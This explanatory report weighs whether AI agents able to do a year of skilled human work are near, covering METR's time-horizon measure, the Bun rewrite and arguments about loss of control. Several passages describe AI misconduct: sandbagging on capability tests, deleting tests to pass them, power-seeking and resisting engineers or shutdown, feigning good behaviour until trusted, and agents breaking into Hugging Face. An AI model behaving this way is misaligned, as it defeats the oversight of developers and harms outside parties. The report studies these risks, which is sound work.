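# Risk from AI systems that can do a year of human work: why some researchers call it near and others speculative

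## The claim in outline

An AI agent is a computer system that works towards a goal over many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a command line. Some researchers argue that agents will soon complete, on their own, work that would take a skilled person a year, and many of them expect this within about five years. They also argue that such agents would pose large risks, some hard to foresee. Others, often looking at the same data, reply that the date is distant, that the danger is overstated, or that the whole scenario is science fiction.

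Researchers can disagree so widely because no such agent exists yet. Both sides have to reason from weaker systems to stronger ones, and they differ over how far that reasoning can be trusted. Critics usually call the claim "speculative", meaning that it rests on steps for which there is little or no direct observation. Both sides agree that part of the claim is speculative in this sense, but they disagree about which part and about what people should do in the meantime.

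### Agents, and measuring them in hours

Present-day agents are built around a large language model, a program that developers first train to predict the next piece of text across an enormous body of writing. The second stage of training is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a problem many times, an automatic check scores the attempts, and the training process adjusts the model to make the kinds of output that scored well more likely. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl (2025) write in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* that all major general-purpose models now go through this second stage, with striking results where answers are easy to verify.

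That last condition matters for nearly everything in the dispute. Code either passes its tests or fails them, so developers can generate millions of scores for it. Nobody can score a choice of research topic that way, because a good choice may take years to show results. In this report, checkable tasks are those with clear, fast feedback, and judgment tasks are those without it.

To run an agent, developers place the trained model in a simple loop. A program gives the model a task and a list of tools. The model writes some reasoning and then a command, such as one to open a file. The program runs the command and adds the result to the model's working text, and the model writes its next command. This continues until the model signals that it has finished or the budget runs out. Beth Barnes founded METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), a non-profit in Berkeley that tests what AI systems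 can do. In an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, she likened the process to imitating a person who keeps asking what to do next.

Much of the argument also depends on METR's measure of a task's difficulty, which is the working time a skilled person needs for it. Marcus's *The latest AI scaling graph* describes one of METR's tasks, which is to write software that processes payments and avoids duplicates when transactions arrive from different time zones and in different currencies. The specification is 3,000 words long, and human experts took 23 hours and 37 minutes on average. METR gives agents many tasks of very different lengths and works out the length at which a model succeeds at a stated rate, usually 50% or 80%. Researchers call this length the model's time horizon, and METR keeps a running record in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. *Why it's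 getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, managed tasks of about 30 seconds. Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, managed about 12 hours, though METR's margin of error for that model ran from 5 hours to 66.

The hours in a time horizon measure a task's difficulty by how long it takes a human, and the agent itself may need far less time. A horizon of 12 hours at 50% means that the model fails half of the tasks that take a human 12 hours.

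A year of human work is about 2,000 hours, and in late 2026 the best models fall well short of it. METR's most recent results appeared on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which extended the older set of tasks. The best models now succeed roughly half the time on checkable tasks that take a person about one work week, or about a fiftieth of a year's work. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, lists OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra among these models. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that they do worse than people on judgment tasks.

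### Four premises and a conclusion

Different writers put the case for concern in different ways, but most versions come down to this:

1. Developers can build systems that do a year of skilled human work on most computer-based tasks.
2. They will probably build them within about five years.
3. These systems could cause very large harm, through their own conduct or in human hands.
4. Tests on weaker systems will miss much of that harm.

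Therefore people should start preparing now.

Premise 1 is a claim about what is possible and gives no date. The word "most" makes it demanding, since an agent that could produce a year's worth of software but could not plan a product or run a negotiation would not satisfy it. Barnes defends the premise against the common view that models can do routine engineering but could never have a scientific insight. She argues that much of human insight consists of having read many papers and noticing that a method from one area fits a problem in another, and models have read more papers than anyone. Her argument is suggestive at best, because it shows that one ingredient of insight is within a machine's reach but not how much of the rest is.

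Premise 2 relies on the measured trend in METR's time horizons, which have doubled every few months. Going from a week to a year takes between five and six doublings. People who make this argument assume that the doubling will continue and that success on METR's tasks indicates success in ordinary work. Most of the criticism is about the second assumption.

Premise 3 covers two kinds of danger, one of which comes from the systems themselves. A system is misaligned when it pursues aims its developers or users did not intend. In a minor case, an agent told to make a program pass its tests might delete the tests. The same fault is more serious in an agent that can carry out a year-long plan, because the plan might include keeping people from interfering. Loss of control means that people can no longer correct or stop AI systems that act against their wishes. Misalignment need not lead to loss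 of control, since people can switch off a misaligned system if they catch it.

The other danger is that a bad owner misuses an obedient system, which can happen without any misalignment. Megan Kinniment of METR gave the example of a coup in an interview with IEEE Spectrum, summarised in Infobae's *La revolución de los modelos de lenguaje pone a prueba los límites* (2025). Seizing a state has always required the cooperation of many people, especially soldiers. If machines could do most of the work, including keeping an army going, a would-be ruler would need fewer people to cooperate.

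Without premise 4, the argument would lose much of its urgency. If every serious danger first appeared in a mild form, in a system too weak to do much damage, people could wait for each one and then fix it. Barnes does not count on this, because a model might recognise a test of dangerous abilities and deliberately do a mediocre job. The testers would then record the same score as for a harmless model. When she gave the interview, shortly after OpenAI released its first model that reasons at length before answering, she did not think it likely that models were doing this, but she objected that the test could not rule it out.

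Proposals for how to prepare vary a good deal. Barnes wants companies to assess the risk before they begin a large training run, because thieves can steal a finished model and staff will want to use it. OpenAI argues in *Research acceleration* (2026) that governments should require laboratories to publish signs that AI is speeding up AI research. According to Rodriguez in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their own successors), Anthropic has promised stronger protection against theft and closer monitoring of its own AI development by the time its AI lets it make two years of progress in one. Zvi raises a more drastic option in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, which is to stop the laboratories altogether.

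The conclusion can have some force even if none of the four premises is certain. Suppose someone gives premise 1 a 50% chance of being true, and gives each later premise a 50% chance if the earlier ones hold. The probability that all four are true is then about 6%. The chance of a catastrophe is lower, because premise 3 is only that the systems *could* do great harm. But Barnes thinks most people would agree that getting the benefits of AI sooner does not justify a 1% risk of destroying civilisation. If she is right, someone who thinks the argument is probably wrong may still have reason to act on its conclusion.

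### Who rejects what

Several METR staff members and the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, consider the risk near. People who hold this view agree far more on the dates than on the odds of disaster. The AI Futures Project's scenario *AI 2027*, published in 2025, had agents completing software tasks that would take a person more than a year by the end of 2027, a date the group has since revised. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra of METR published forecasts for that year. About a month later, she wrote in Planned Obsolescence's *i underestimated ai capabilities again* (2026) that her software engineering forecasts already looked much too conservative. Zvi is more pessimistic than either. He thinks everyone will probably die if AI systems take over AI research as fast as a simple extrapolation suggests.

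Most of the critics who have engaged with the measurements dispute premise 2, on different grounds. The technology writer Ramez Naam, in *The Real World vs the Graphs*, accepts that today's systems are impressive but denies that the charts describe them properly. He derives task lengths of about 16 minutes and 9 minutes, at 80% success, from figures that OpenAI and Google have published on how their own researchers use agents. If his estimates are the better guide, systems that can do a year of work are much further away than the forecasts imply.

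Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of the field's claims, objects to the inference itself. In May 2026 a new Anthropic model, Claude Mythos Preview, reached 16 hours on METR's chart and alarmed many readers. Marcus replied in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that the chart covers only software development and that a model that succeeds half the time is not reliable. He saw no evidence that the model was an important step towards broad superintelligence. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, criticises the evidence more strongly but is more cautious about the future. He thinks METR's tasks are so artificial that they reveal almost nothing about whether the feared scenarios will happen. He therefore rejects the support for premise 2 but gives no reason to think the premise is false, so someone who accepts his whole argument should be unsure about the date rather than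 confident that it is late.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor are harder to classify, and people often misclassify them. Their framework, "AI as normal technology", treats AI as comparable in scale to the industrial revolution, and in a conference keynote published as *What will be left for us to work on?* (AI as Normal Technology, 2026), Narayanan says that they are not AI sceptics. He does deny that any achievement in a laboratory will suddenly replace human workers. Factories took some forty years to reorganise around electricity, and he expects a similar process with AI. He adds that over about two years the accuracy of leading models rose steeply, while their reliability, meaning roughly whether they behave the same way each time and fail gracefully, gained only five or ten percentage points. All this counts against premise 2 if "able to do a year of work" means able to do it dependably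 in a real organisation, but counts for much less if the worry is about a system that never leaves the company that built it.

Narayanan also comes closest to doubting premise 1. He argues that language models are nowhere near making the surprising connections between distant fields that mark great scientific work, and that researchers do not even know how to test for such creativity. Marcus has a related doubt. He credits much of the recent progress to conventional software tools, such as code interpreters, that developers have added to the models, and he sees no proof that language models can keep improving just by getting larger. Both doubts concern present methods, and the claim that no machine could ever do a year of skilled work would need a different and much stronger argument.

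One can also accept the dates but reject premise 3, expecting very capable agents to arrive soon and remain tools. Narayanan suggests something similar when he compares the future office worker to a crane operator, who stays in charge while the machine does the heavy lifting. The comparison is plausible as an account of jobs, which is how he offers it, since a firm has good reason to keep an unreliable agent away from high-stakes decisions. It does not address Kinniment's coup scenario, in which the danger comes from the person in charge.

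Anyone who rejects premise 4 expects dangers to become apparent in time to address them. This view has some support. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, and OpenAI reports that the growth of its safety and alignment research picked up significantly after its response to the incident. The company thus acted on a warning from a system that was far from able to do a year of human work. But the warning was itself a real intrusion into another organisation. Barnes grants that when a company releases a model to the public, outside experts can find its dangers and the company can usually withdraw it. She worries about the models that companies build and use internally, where no outsider can notice problems.

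Finally, a person can accept all four premises and still put other problems first. Money and expert attention are limited, and harms that people already suffer also need both. Longer time horizons on METR's chart would not settle this disagreement, because it depends on how much weight to give a small or uncertain chance of an enormous loss compared with a smaller loss that is certain.

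## What counts as a year of human work

In May 2026 an engineer at Anthropic used AI agents to rewrite a large program in a different programming language. He estimated that the job would have taken three people a year. Six months later, as Faisal reported, METR's chart put the best models at about one work week. Both figures can be right because "a year of human work" has several meanings, and converting the year into 2,000 hours doesn't specify which one is meant.

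### Five readings

Someone who claims that an agent can do a year of work might have any of these in mind:

- One long task, in which a single line of reasoning runs for a year and each step depends on what the earlier ones turned up.
- A bundle of short tasks that add up to 2,000 hours, such as checking 2,000 unrelated contracts for an hour each.
- A large project that people can split into parts, as long as the parts fit together at the end.
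- A year unattended, in which the agent runs for twelve calendar months and nobody steps in.
- A year in a job, with colleagues, feedback and goals that change along the way.

People who design tests for agents face the same ambiguity. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage* (2026) lengthens tasks either by making them deeper, so that more steps build on one another, or by making them broader, so that one job contains several independent ones. It doesn't count extra steps caused by incompetence, such as when an agent takes 50 actions on a short task because it keeps failing at the same point. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes a 22-minute run of 98 actions. The ones that mattered were the only two that changed anything in the outside world, when the agent renamed an account and sent a message to the wrong person. The paper concludes that no single step count defines a long task,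 and that a task is long when its outcome depends on keeping track of what has already happened or on recovering from mistakes.

A bundle of short tasks is not a long task by that definition, however many hours it takes in total. METR likewise treats a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could do them at once.

Not all the premises of the argument for concern need the same reading of "a year of work." Premise 1, that developers can build systems that do a year of skilled work on most computer-based tasks, would be nearly trivial if a bundle of tasks were enough. The job reading would make it stricter than the argument requires, since an agent could be dangerous without being a good colleague. Premise 1 is best read as referring to large projects and long tasks that nobody can split. Premise 2 puts a date on premise 1,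 so it has to keep the same reading. METR's trend comes from coherent tasks for one person, so anyone who takes the date from this trend and then cites a neatly divided project as proof that the date has come is using two different measures.

Premise 3 is about harm. To work against its developers, an agent would have to pursue an aim through setbacks and without supervision, which means both carrying out a large project and running unattended for a long time. The coup that Kinniment described requires machines that can do the jobs of officials and soldiers.

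Premise 4, that tests on weaker systems will miss much of the danger, loses much of its support on the bundle reading. If a year of work were only 2,000 separate hours, testers could sample a few hundred of them and learn most of what there was to know. Barnes's worry about models that deliberately do badly on tests would remain. Apart from that, short tests miss something only when later steps depend on earlier ones, because an agent in its eighth month then faces situations that no one-hour test contains.

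### Ngo's scale

In 2023, the AI researcher Richard Ngo proposed a scale based on how long human experts get to do a task. He thought it had become unhelpful to treat artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a machine as capable as people in every area, as a single threshold. Under his definition, a system is a t-AGI if it outperforms most experts at most kinds of mental work when each expert gets time t. The time limit applies only to the experts. His examples follow.

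| Time the expert has | Tasks on which the system would have to win |
|---|---|
| 1 second | Trivia, recognising objects in pictures, judging whether a sentence is grammatical |
| 1 minute | Questions about a short passage, looking up facts, simple computer tasks |
| 1 hour | Exams, short articles, most tasks in office professions, such as a diagnosis or a legal opinion |
| 1 day | Insightful essays, business negotiations, new apps, reviews of scientific papers |
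| 1 month | Founding a start-up, supervising a large project, making a new scientific discovery |
| 1 year | Basically everything |

The last row needs some defence, since many projects take longer than a year. Ngo gives the example of proving Fermat's Last Theorem. He argues that people can almost always divide such projects into smaller pieces, and that someone working on one piece doesn't need to keep the whole project in mind, although it often helps. A system that beat experts at every piece of up to a year would therefore beat them at almost every project.

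Ngo also thought that length in particular would be hard for AI, because the longer an agent runs, the further its situation drifts from anything in its training. Training on long tasks also takes more computing power and calendar time, so developers can collect fewer examples. He added that people are not very good at staying coherent over long periods either.

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025), which introduced METR's time horizon, credits Ngo with the idea of rating AI by human time. But its measure is much easier to satisfy than his. Ngo requires a system to beat most experts on most cognitive tasks, whereas a time horizon requires it to succeed half the time on tasks that mostly involve software. A model could have a one-year time horizon and still not qualify as a one-hour AGI under Ngo's definition.

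### How METR computes a time horizon

METR begins by timing people. It hired professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, and asked them to finish each task as fast as they could. The 2025 paper draws on more than 800 attempts totaling 2,529 hours. The tasks take people from one second to 30 hours. For example, picking the right file from a list takes three seconds, and speeding up a program for testing financial trades takes eight hours. METR had no human times for 21 tasks, so it used its researchers' estimates.

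When several people succeed at a task, METR takes the geometric mean of their times. If one person needs an hour and another needs four, the task counts as two hours, while an ordinary average would give two and a half. David Rein, a co-author of the paper, explains in AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* that METR does not want people who take far longer than others to dominate the estimate. METR excludes failed attempts. Rein agrees that a skilled person's failure is evidence that a task is hard, but he thinks METR would need many more attempts to make good use of it.

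Agents then attempt each task about eight times, and METR marks each attempt as a success or a failure. Finally, METR fits a curve for each model:

P(success) = σ(β × (log h − log t))

Here t is the time the task takes a human, h is the model's 50% time horizon, and β controls how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The S-shaped function σ turns any number into a probability and equals one half at zero. When t equals h, the bracket is zero, so the predicted chance of success is 50%.

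Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons. If a model has a 50% horizon of 40 hours and an 80% horizon of 8 hours, β is about 0.86, and the same curve gives the model roughly a 3% chance of completing a 2,000-hour task. That 3% estimate is very unreliable. After METR (2026) enlarged its task set in January, only 31 of the 228 tasks took people eight hours or more. METR has since added longer ones, but a year is still far beyond the task lengths for which there is much data.

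Extrapolating the curve is also difficult because human time converts unevenly into difficulty for AI. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), a statistical study of METR's data, finds that human time predicts difficulty well across the whole set of tasks, but that a jump in a model's horizon between 2 and 30 minutes does not reflect the same change in difficulty as the same jump elsewhere. Nobody has the data to determine how human time relates to difficulty at 2,000 hours.

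The 50% success rate is an average across tasks. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. METR reports that on tasks close to that length, it always succeeded at around a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest, so repeated attempts do not help on many tasks.

Time is also an odd measure of difficulty. Daniel Filan, who interviewed Rein, pointed out that multiplying two two-digit numbers by hand takes a couple of minutes, and that someone who knows how to solve a simple differential equation may need no more time, though the equation seems harder. Rein replied that METR leaves expertise out on purpose. Models already answer science questions that few people can but still fail at errands, and he wants to measure what they lack. He guesses that time roughly tracks the number of actions a task requires, though he calls the idea "mushy".

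### What the number does not mean

Thomas Kwa, who led the original work with Ben West, set out the common misreadings in a note that METR published in January 2026. One is to take the horizon for the time an AI can work on its own. Another is to assume that people can hand over every task shorter than the horizon. They can't, because some work is worth automating only if the system gets it right at least 98% of the time. A model with twice the horizon also does not automate twice as much, because its remaining failures tend to be more complicated and take people longer to sort out. Horizons also vary between kinds of work. Kwa reports that they are similar for mathematics and software but 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks where the model has to operate a computer by looking at the screen. If that ratio still held, a model with a 40-hour horizon in programming would have a horizon of 24 minutes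 to an hour on those tasks.

How long a task takes also depends on who does it. When METR tested agents on problems from its own code, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to fix them as the people who maintained the code, and the agents' results matched the contractors' times. METR therefore compares its horizons to the work of a new hire. The gap between a new hire and a maintainer is large over a few hours, but it should shrink over a year as the new hire learns the code. This learning is part of a year of human work, and a set of separate tasks leaves it out.

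Kwa is most doubtful about extending the measure to months or years, because METR's tasks were all self-contained, while most work that takes months involves other people. A three-year horizon might mean that an AI could replace a person on a three-year project if it got the same feedback from a manager, or that it could do the person's job with no help. He thinks there is no right answer as to which it means, because METR had no tasks in which an agent goes back and forth with a person.

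It seems fairer to count an agent as doing a year of human work even if it needs a review every Friday, because skilled people rarely go a year without anyone commenting on their work. Whether an agent needs these reviews also matters for loss of control, since each one is a chance to notice that something is wrong.

Kwa still defends the measure for its original purpose. He trusts the growth in horizons over several years far more than any single model's figure.

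### Cotra's doubt about year-long tasks

Ngo argued that few tasks take more than a year because longer work can be divided into pieces. In her Planned Obsolescence post of early 2026, Ajeya Cotra asks whether much shorter tasks can be divided too. Splitting a one-hour job, such as fixing a failed test, among several people would be absurd, since each action depends on the one before. A small browser game that takes a day divides a little better, though the parts keep affecting one another. Work that takes a month divides fairly well, and a team may even benefit from writing down how the pieces fit. Projects of several person-years nearly always go to teams and have milestones.

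Cotra concludes that very few tasks take a year in the way that fixing a simple bug takes an hour. She suspects that most big software projects are really "a bunch of few-week tasks in a trenchcoat". In the extreme case, agents that could consistently do 80-hour tasks could make progress on a project of any size. Some would assign the work, others would do it, and all would keep records good enough that no single agent had to understand the whole project.

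She does not think this will fully work. People on a project rely on a shared sense of where it is going, and much of that is never written down. Dividing a six-month project into pieces that people could complete without the wider picture might itself take two months. But agents are cheap to run and could write far more documentation than a human team would tolerate. She expects the approach to succeed with a surprisingly large class of software projects.

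The word "consistently" matters because a year of work divides into 25 pieces of 80 hours. An agent that got each piece right 80% of the time would get all 25 right on the first attempt well under 1% of the time. The method therefore depends on finding the bad pieces and redoing them, which takes little effort for checkable tasks and a lot for judgment tasks.

One of Cotra's colleagues at METR has proposed measuring tasks by the calendar time a large team would need instead. For short tasks this is about the same as the time one person would need, so the choice hardly mattered in METR's older tests. For longer tasks the two can differ greatly. Checking the 2,000 contracts would take an hour, because 2,000 people could check one each. A large project might take weeks. A task that would still take the team about a year would be long in the sense that worries people most. If the team's time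 is the better guide to difficulty, horizons measured by one person's time should begin to grow faster than their past trend.

The proposal makes the five readings easier to tell apart but would be hard to carry out. METR already finds it very expensive to pay individuals to attempt its tasks, and timing whole teams on month-long projects would cost far more.

### The port of Bun

Bun is a program that runs software written in JavaScript, and its command-line tool has more than 22 million downloads a month. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how Bun's creator, Jarred Sumner, used an unreleased Anthropic model to move it from the language Zig to Rust, which rules out many common memory errors. The Zig version had 535,496 lines of code. The port took 11 days in May 2026, and Sumner published his account in July. He is not a neutral source, because he works for Anthropic, which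 made the model and bought Bun in December 2025.

Sumner spent about three hours with the model working out how patterns in one language should translate into the other, and had it write the results into a guide. He tried the method on three files before running it on all 1,448. At the peak, about 64 copies of the model worked at once. One copy translated a file, and two others checked the result for mistakes without seeing the first copy's reasoning. Early on, the copies ran commands that interfered with one another's work, and Sumner had to change their instructions. He spent most of the 11 days reading the output for problems and adjusting the process.

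The port cost around $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices. Sumner merged the new code after it passed all of Bun's existing tests, which contain about a million checks. He later counted 19 new bugs, all since fixed, and 128 old bugs that the new version fixes. The developer Willison (2026) inspected his own copy of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, and found convincing signs that it was already running the Rust version.

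Sumner's estimate of three engineers for a year comes to about 6,000 hours. Nobody timed the work, but the estimate isn't outlandish. According to The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, a team that expects to finish a rewrite in nine months may well need 18 months, or more than two years, because other people keep adding features to the original. Some of the human year therefore goes to keeping up with changes that accumulate because the work is slow. An agent team that finishes in 11 days hardly has to deal with such changes.

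The port is a good example of a large project that agents completed in pieces, so it supports Cotra's view. It was also unusually easy to divide. The old code was already split into files averaging about 370 lines, and it specified exactly what the new code had to do. The tests did not depend on the programming language, so they could find the bad pieces. Sumner planned the port and monitored the work. Willison calls the result an extremely sophisticated piece of engineering with agents.

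Sumner spent a year writing the first version of Bun, largely by himself. That was also a year of human work, but he had to decide what the program should be. The port is not evidence that agents could have done that year's work.

### Work that is harder to divide

Cotra's own candidate for a real year-long task is proving a hard conjecture that a mathematician struggles with for a year before breaking through. Extra people might not help much, since each failed approach teaches the mathematician something about what to try next. But a year is how long this person took, and a model might take another route. If a model had read the right paper in a neighbouring field and found the proof in an afternoon, it would have completed a year-long task under METR's definition. That would not show that it could pursue a plan for a year, which is the ability that matters for loss of control.

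A participant in the discussion of Ngo's scale compared two tasks that would each take a person about a month: summarising a 10,000-page book and doing original research on lidar, a way of measuring distance with laser light. This critic expected language models to be able to summarise the book fairly soon, but thought they couldn't do the research without new breakthroughs in algorithms. Lidar research requires a person to build up new ideas that depend on one another, whereas someone else has already done that for the book.

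Ngo agreed that models would soon write passable summaries, but thought they would need much longer to match what a typical expert could produce in a month, because the expert would also explore how the book's ideas connect. So the required quality can change which reading applies. A rough summary is a bundle, because agents can take a chapter each. But writing a really good one requires noticing when something on page 9,000 changes the meaning of something on page 40, and whoever writes it has to hold both in mind.

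The lidar case is harder to discount. Each experiment affects which one to do next, and it may be months before anyone knows whether the choice was good. The closest recent evidence comes from AI research, where METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems. Newsroom America reports that METR's staff found none of them useful. Present models did poorly, but a result on one task is far too little to show that language models can never do such work.

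A year as an office manager is largely a bundle of short tasks, such as placing an order, drawing up a rota or having an awkward conversation about the kitchen, but doing them well depends on knowledge built up over months. After ten months, a good manager knows which supplier is always late and which colleague agrees to everything and then doesn't do it, and this affects hundreds of small decisions. The goals also change, and success depends largely on what other people think. A time horizon does not measure any of this, since the job has no finishing point and no automatic check. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) noted that the agents of that time could not reliably do even the work of a remote executive assistant. Models have improved a great deal since then, but a longer horizon on software tasks is weak evidence that they could now do such a job for a year.

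### How much of a year AI already does

Agents come closest to doing a year of human work when the work is a bundle of short tasks. If a model can do each task, developers can run as many copies as they can pay for, and 2,000 hours of work may take an afternoon. But agents that succeed 80% of the time will fail at 400 of 2,000 one-hour tasks, and somebody has to find those failures. Agents can already complete a year of work in this sense when a program can check the results, but much of the saving is lost when only a person can judge them.

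AI agents have also done large projects, at least in software with a clear specification, thorough tests and a skilled person in charge. The best example is the port of Bun, which amounted to well over one person-year of work. The port doesn't show whether agents can divide up a project whose goal is still vague.

An AI agent can easily be left running unattended for a long time, but getting useful work from it is hard. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites Vending-Bench, a test in which an agent manages a simulated vending-machine business. A run can exceed 20 million tokens (the short pieces of text that models process), although each decision is simple. The work on Bun was difficult, but it lasted 11 days and Sumner was watching for most of them. Neither case comes near a year of difficult, unsupervised work, which the loss-of-control version of premise 3 requires.

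When a program can check the result, the best models succeed about half the time on single tasks that would take a person about a fiftieth of a year. There is no comparable figure for a year of work in the sense of doing a job, and the nearest evidence comes from inside the AI companies. OpenAI estimates that by October 2026 its agents completed 35% of research tasks that would take a person four to eight hours without help, and says people remain central to the work.

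## Why systems with that ability could be dangerous

According to premise 3, systems that can do a year of skilled work could cause very large harm. People who accept this premise have four main routes to such harm in mind. An agent might pursue an aim that nobody gave it, and keep at it for as long as it can keep up any project. A developer might run so many copies that they outmatch any human organisation. The copies might produce more work than people can check. Or the agents might obey an owner who is a criminal or a would-be dictator.

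Running many copies of an AI system adds to the risk even if each copy can do only short tasks. But an unintended aim is most dangerous in a system that can work unattended for a long time.

### Aims that last as long as the work

Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), written for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, develops the argument about unintended aims in detail. He considers systems that beat the best humans at work that brings power today, such as hacking, persuasion or military strategy, and that can make plans and work out how gaining or losing power would affect those plans. If such a system has a faulty objective, he argues, it will by default have a reason to seek power, because money, computers and freedom from interference help with almost any objective. Writers on AI risk call this idea instrumental convergence.

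One of Carlsmith's examples is a system that manages an electricity grid. Its designers want it to supply two towns, but a flaw in its objective makes it supply only one during certain storms. People in the other town may suffer badly, but the harm is limited. It would be far worse if the system broke into other computers to get more processing power for its calculations, or resisted engineers who tried to take it off the grid. Carlsmith contrasts such a system with nuclear contamination, which is hard to clean up but does not work against the people cleaning it.

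Simple AI systems have already learned to acquire resources that nobody rewarded them for acquiring. OpenAI trained two teams to play hide and seek in a simulated world with movable blocks and ramps. The hiders were rewarded only for staying out of sight, and the seekers only for seeing them. Both teams learned to take control of the blocks and ramps, and the hiders locked the ramps away before the seekers could reach them. Carlsmith admits that it isn't clear how much planning these systems did. The experiment shows that training can produce resource-gathering as a by-product, but it doesn't show that an agent would plan to take power from people.

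How far ahead an agent plans matters because power takes time to gain and use. An agent whose objective expires this afternoon gains nothing from money that arrives next month. Carlsmith thinks systems with long-term objectives are the most dangerous, since they can also make temporary sacrifices, such as behaving well until their developers trust them. Developers might therefore reduce the risk by giving systems only short-term objectives. But companies have long-term goals and will want AI systems to run factories and manage experiments. Carlsmith also expects that training on tasks with many successive steps will tend to produce systems that plan far ahead.

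In *Regulating advanced artificial agents* (*Science*, 2024), Cohen, Kolt and colleagues make a similar argument about reinforcement learning. Suppose developers give a very capable agent the objective of maximising a reward that people can withhold. An agent that plans far enough ahead can expect more reward if nobody can withhold it, so it has a strong incentive to remove people from the process if it gets the chance. They extend the point to all long-term planning agents. They doubt that tests would reveal this tendency in a sufficiently capable agent, and they want regulators to forbid developers from building such an agent.

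How far this applies to an agent that does a year of work depends on how its developers train it. A critic in the discussion of *Behaviorist RL reward functions lead to scheming* pointed out that training encourages a hidden bid for power only if the bid brings a benefit within the period over which training scores the agent, and that this period is still short. Developers could lengthen it to prepare agents for longer tasks. Or, as Cotra described, they could divide a year's project into 80-hour pieces, so that no agent would need training on anything longer than two working weeks. Dividing the work looks safer, although the critic accepted that long-term aims might appear by accident even when training is short. As a precaution, the critic favoured rewarding each step according to whether people approve of it, rather than how things eventually turn out.

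The philosopher David Thorstad thinks that arguments of this kind skip a step. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates three claims that other writers often run together:

- Power would help many agents to achieve their goals.
- Many agents will therefore pursue power.
- They will pursue it so far that, if they succeed, humanity permanently loses control of its future.

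Only the last claim leads to catastrophe, and it is much stronger than the others. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. Likewise, an agent could find power useful but have other aims that count against taking it.

Thorstad accepts that AI systems will be somewhat misaligned. A system that placed slightly too much value on people drinking green tea would be misaligned but not dangerous. The argument requires a flaw that makes the system give far too little weight to human disempowerment, or so much weight to some other goal that it overrides everything else. Thorstad finds no example close to that scale, and many of the known cases of misalignment come from very simple systems.

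Thorstad also thinks some of the famous examples are out of date. The computer scientist Stuart Russell once imagined a superintelligent machine that is told to cure cancer as fast as possible and gives everyone tumours so that it can run more trials. When Thorstad put this case to GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, it refused and explained that the purpose of curing cancer is to save lives and prevent suffering. Developers who can state a goal in ordinary language don't have to reduce it to a crude formula, so he sees less reason to expect a disastrous misreading.

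A model's answer to a question about tumours is good evidence of whether it understands what people want, but weak evidence of how it would act as an agent six months into a project, with a deadline approaching and a way round the rules. Carlsmith had already argued that capable systems would probably understand what people want, and that the hard part is getting them to pursue it.

Carlsmith also answers the bank robbery example. Most people never try to start a billion-dollar company because the effort isn't worth it to them, but most would cross the street to pick up a cheque for a billion dollars. How much power someone seeks depends partly on how easy it is to get, and a very capable agent might find it easy. But picking up a cheque harms nobody, and the dispute is about whether an agent would take power at other people's expense. Neither writer has direct evidence about that, and Carlsmith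 lists this step among those where his concepts are most likely to mislead. In 2021 he put the chance of an existential catastrophe of this kind by 2070, meaning the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, at about 5%. A year later he raised it to more than 10%.

A separate doubt is whether agents could pursue any aim consistently for a year, wrong or right. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, usually gave models the same question or task at least 30 times and divided their errors into two parts:

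error = bias² + variance

Bias is the consistent part of a model's error, as when it picks the same wrong answer every time. Variance is the part that changes from one attempt to the next. The share of the total error that comes from variance measures how incoherent the failures are, from 0 for a model that always fails in the same way to 1 for a model whose errors are all inconsistent.

The tasks included science questions, software repairs and questions about AI safety, and the models included Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini. The longer the models reasoned or the more actions they took, the less coherent their failures became. This also held between long and short attempts at the same question, so the difficulty of the questions does not fully explain it. Larger models were more coherent on easy questions, but not on the hardest ones. Hägele and colleagues expect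 that advanced systems will sometimes cause something like industrial accidents, and think they are less likely to pursue a wrong goal consistently.

These results are reassuring about the models tested, but less so about an agent that can do a year of work, because it would have to notice and correct its own mistakes for months. If it could do that while pursuing an assigned aim, it could presumably do so while pursuing an unintended one. Hägele and colleagues also believe that the training objective in their tasks matched what people wanted. They worry that where the two differ, variance will shrink as models improve, until mistakes in the objective account for most of the error.

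### Hundreds of millions of copies

A skilled person takes decades to train and can do one job at a time. Once developers have trained a model, they can run as many copies as their computers allow. Karnofsky (2022), in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, estimated how many that might be. He took his figures from a forecasting report by Cotra and imagined that around 2036 somebody builds a system able to do anything a person can do while working remotely from a computer. He assumed that training it takes 10³⁰ calculations and that running one copy takes 10¹⁴ calculations a second. The computing power that trained the system could therefore run copies for a total of

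10³⁰ ÷ 10¹⁴ = 10¹⁶ seconds, or about 300 million years.

That is enough for 300 million copies to work for a year each. Karnofsky writes that this is more than a thousand times the staff of Google or Intel, and between 5% and 10% of the world's working-age population. The copies could then earn money to pay for more computers, which could run more copies.

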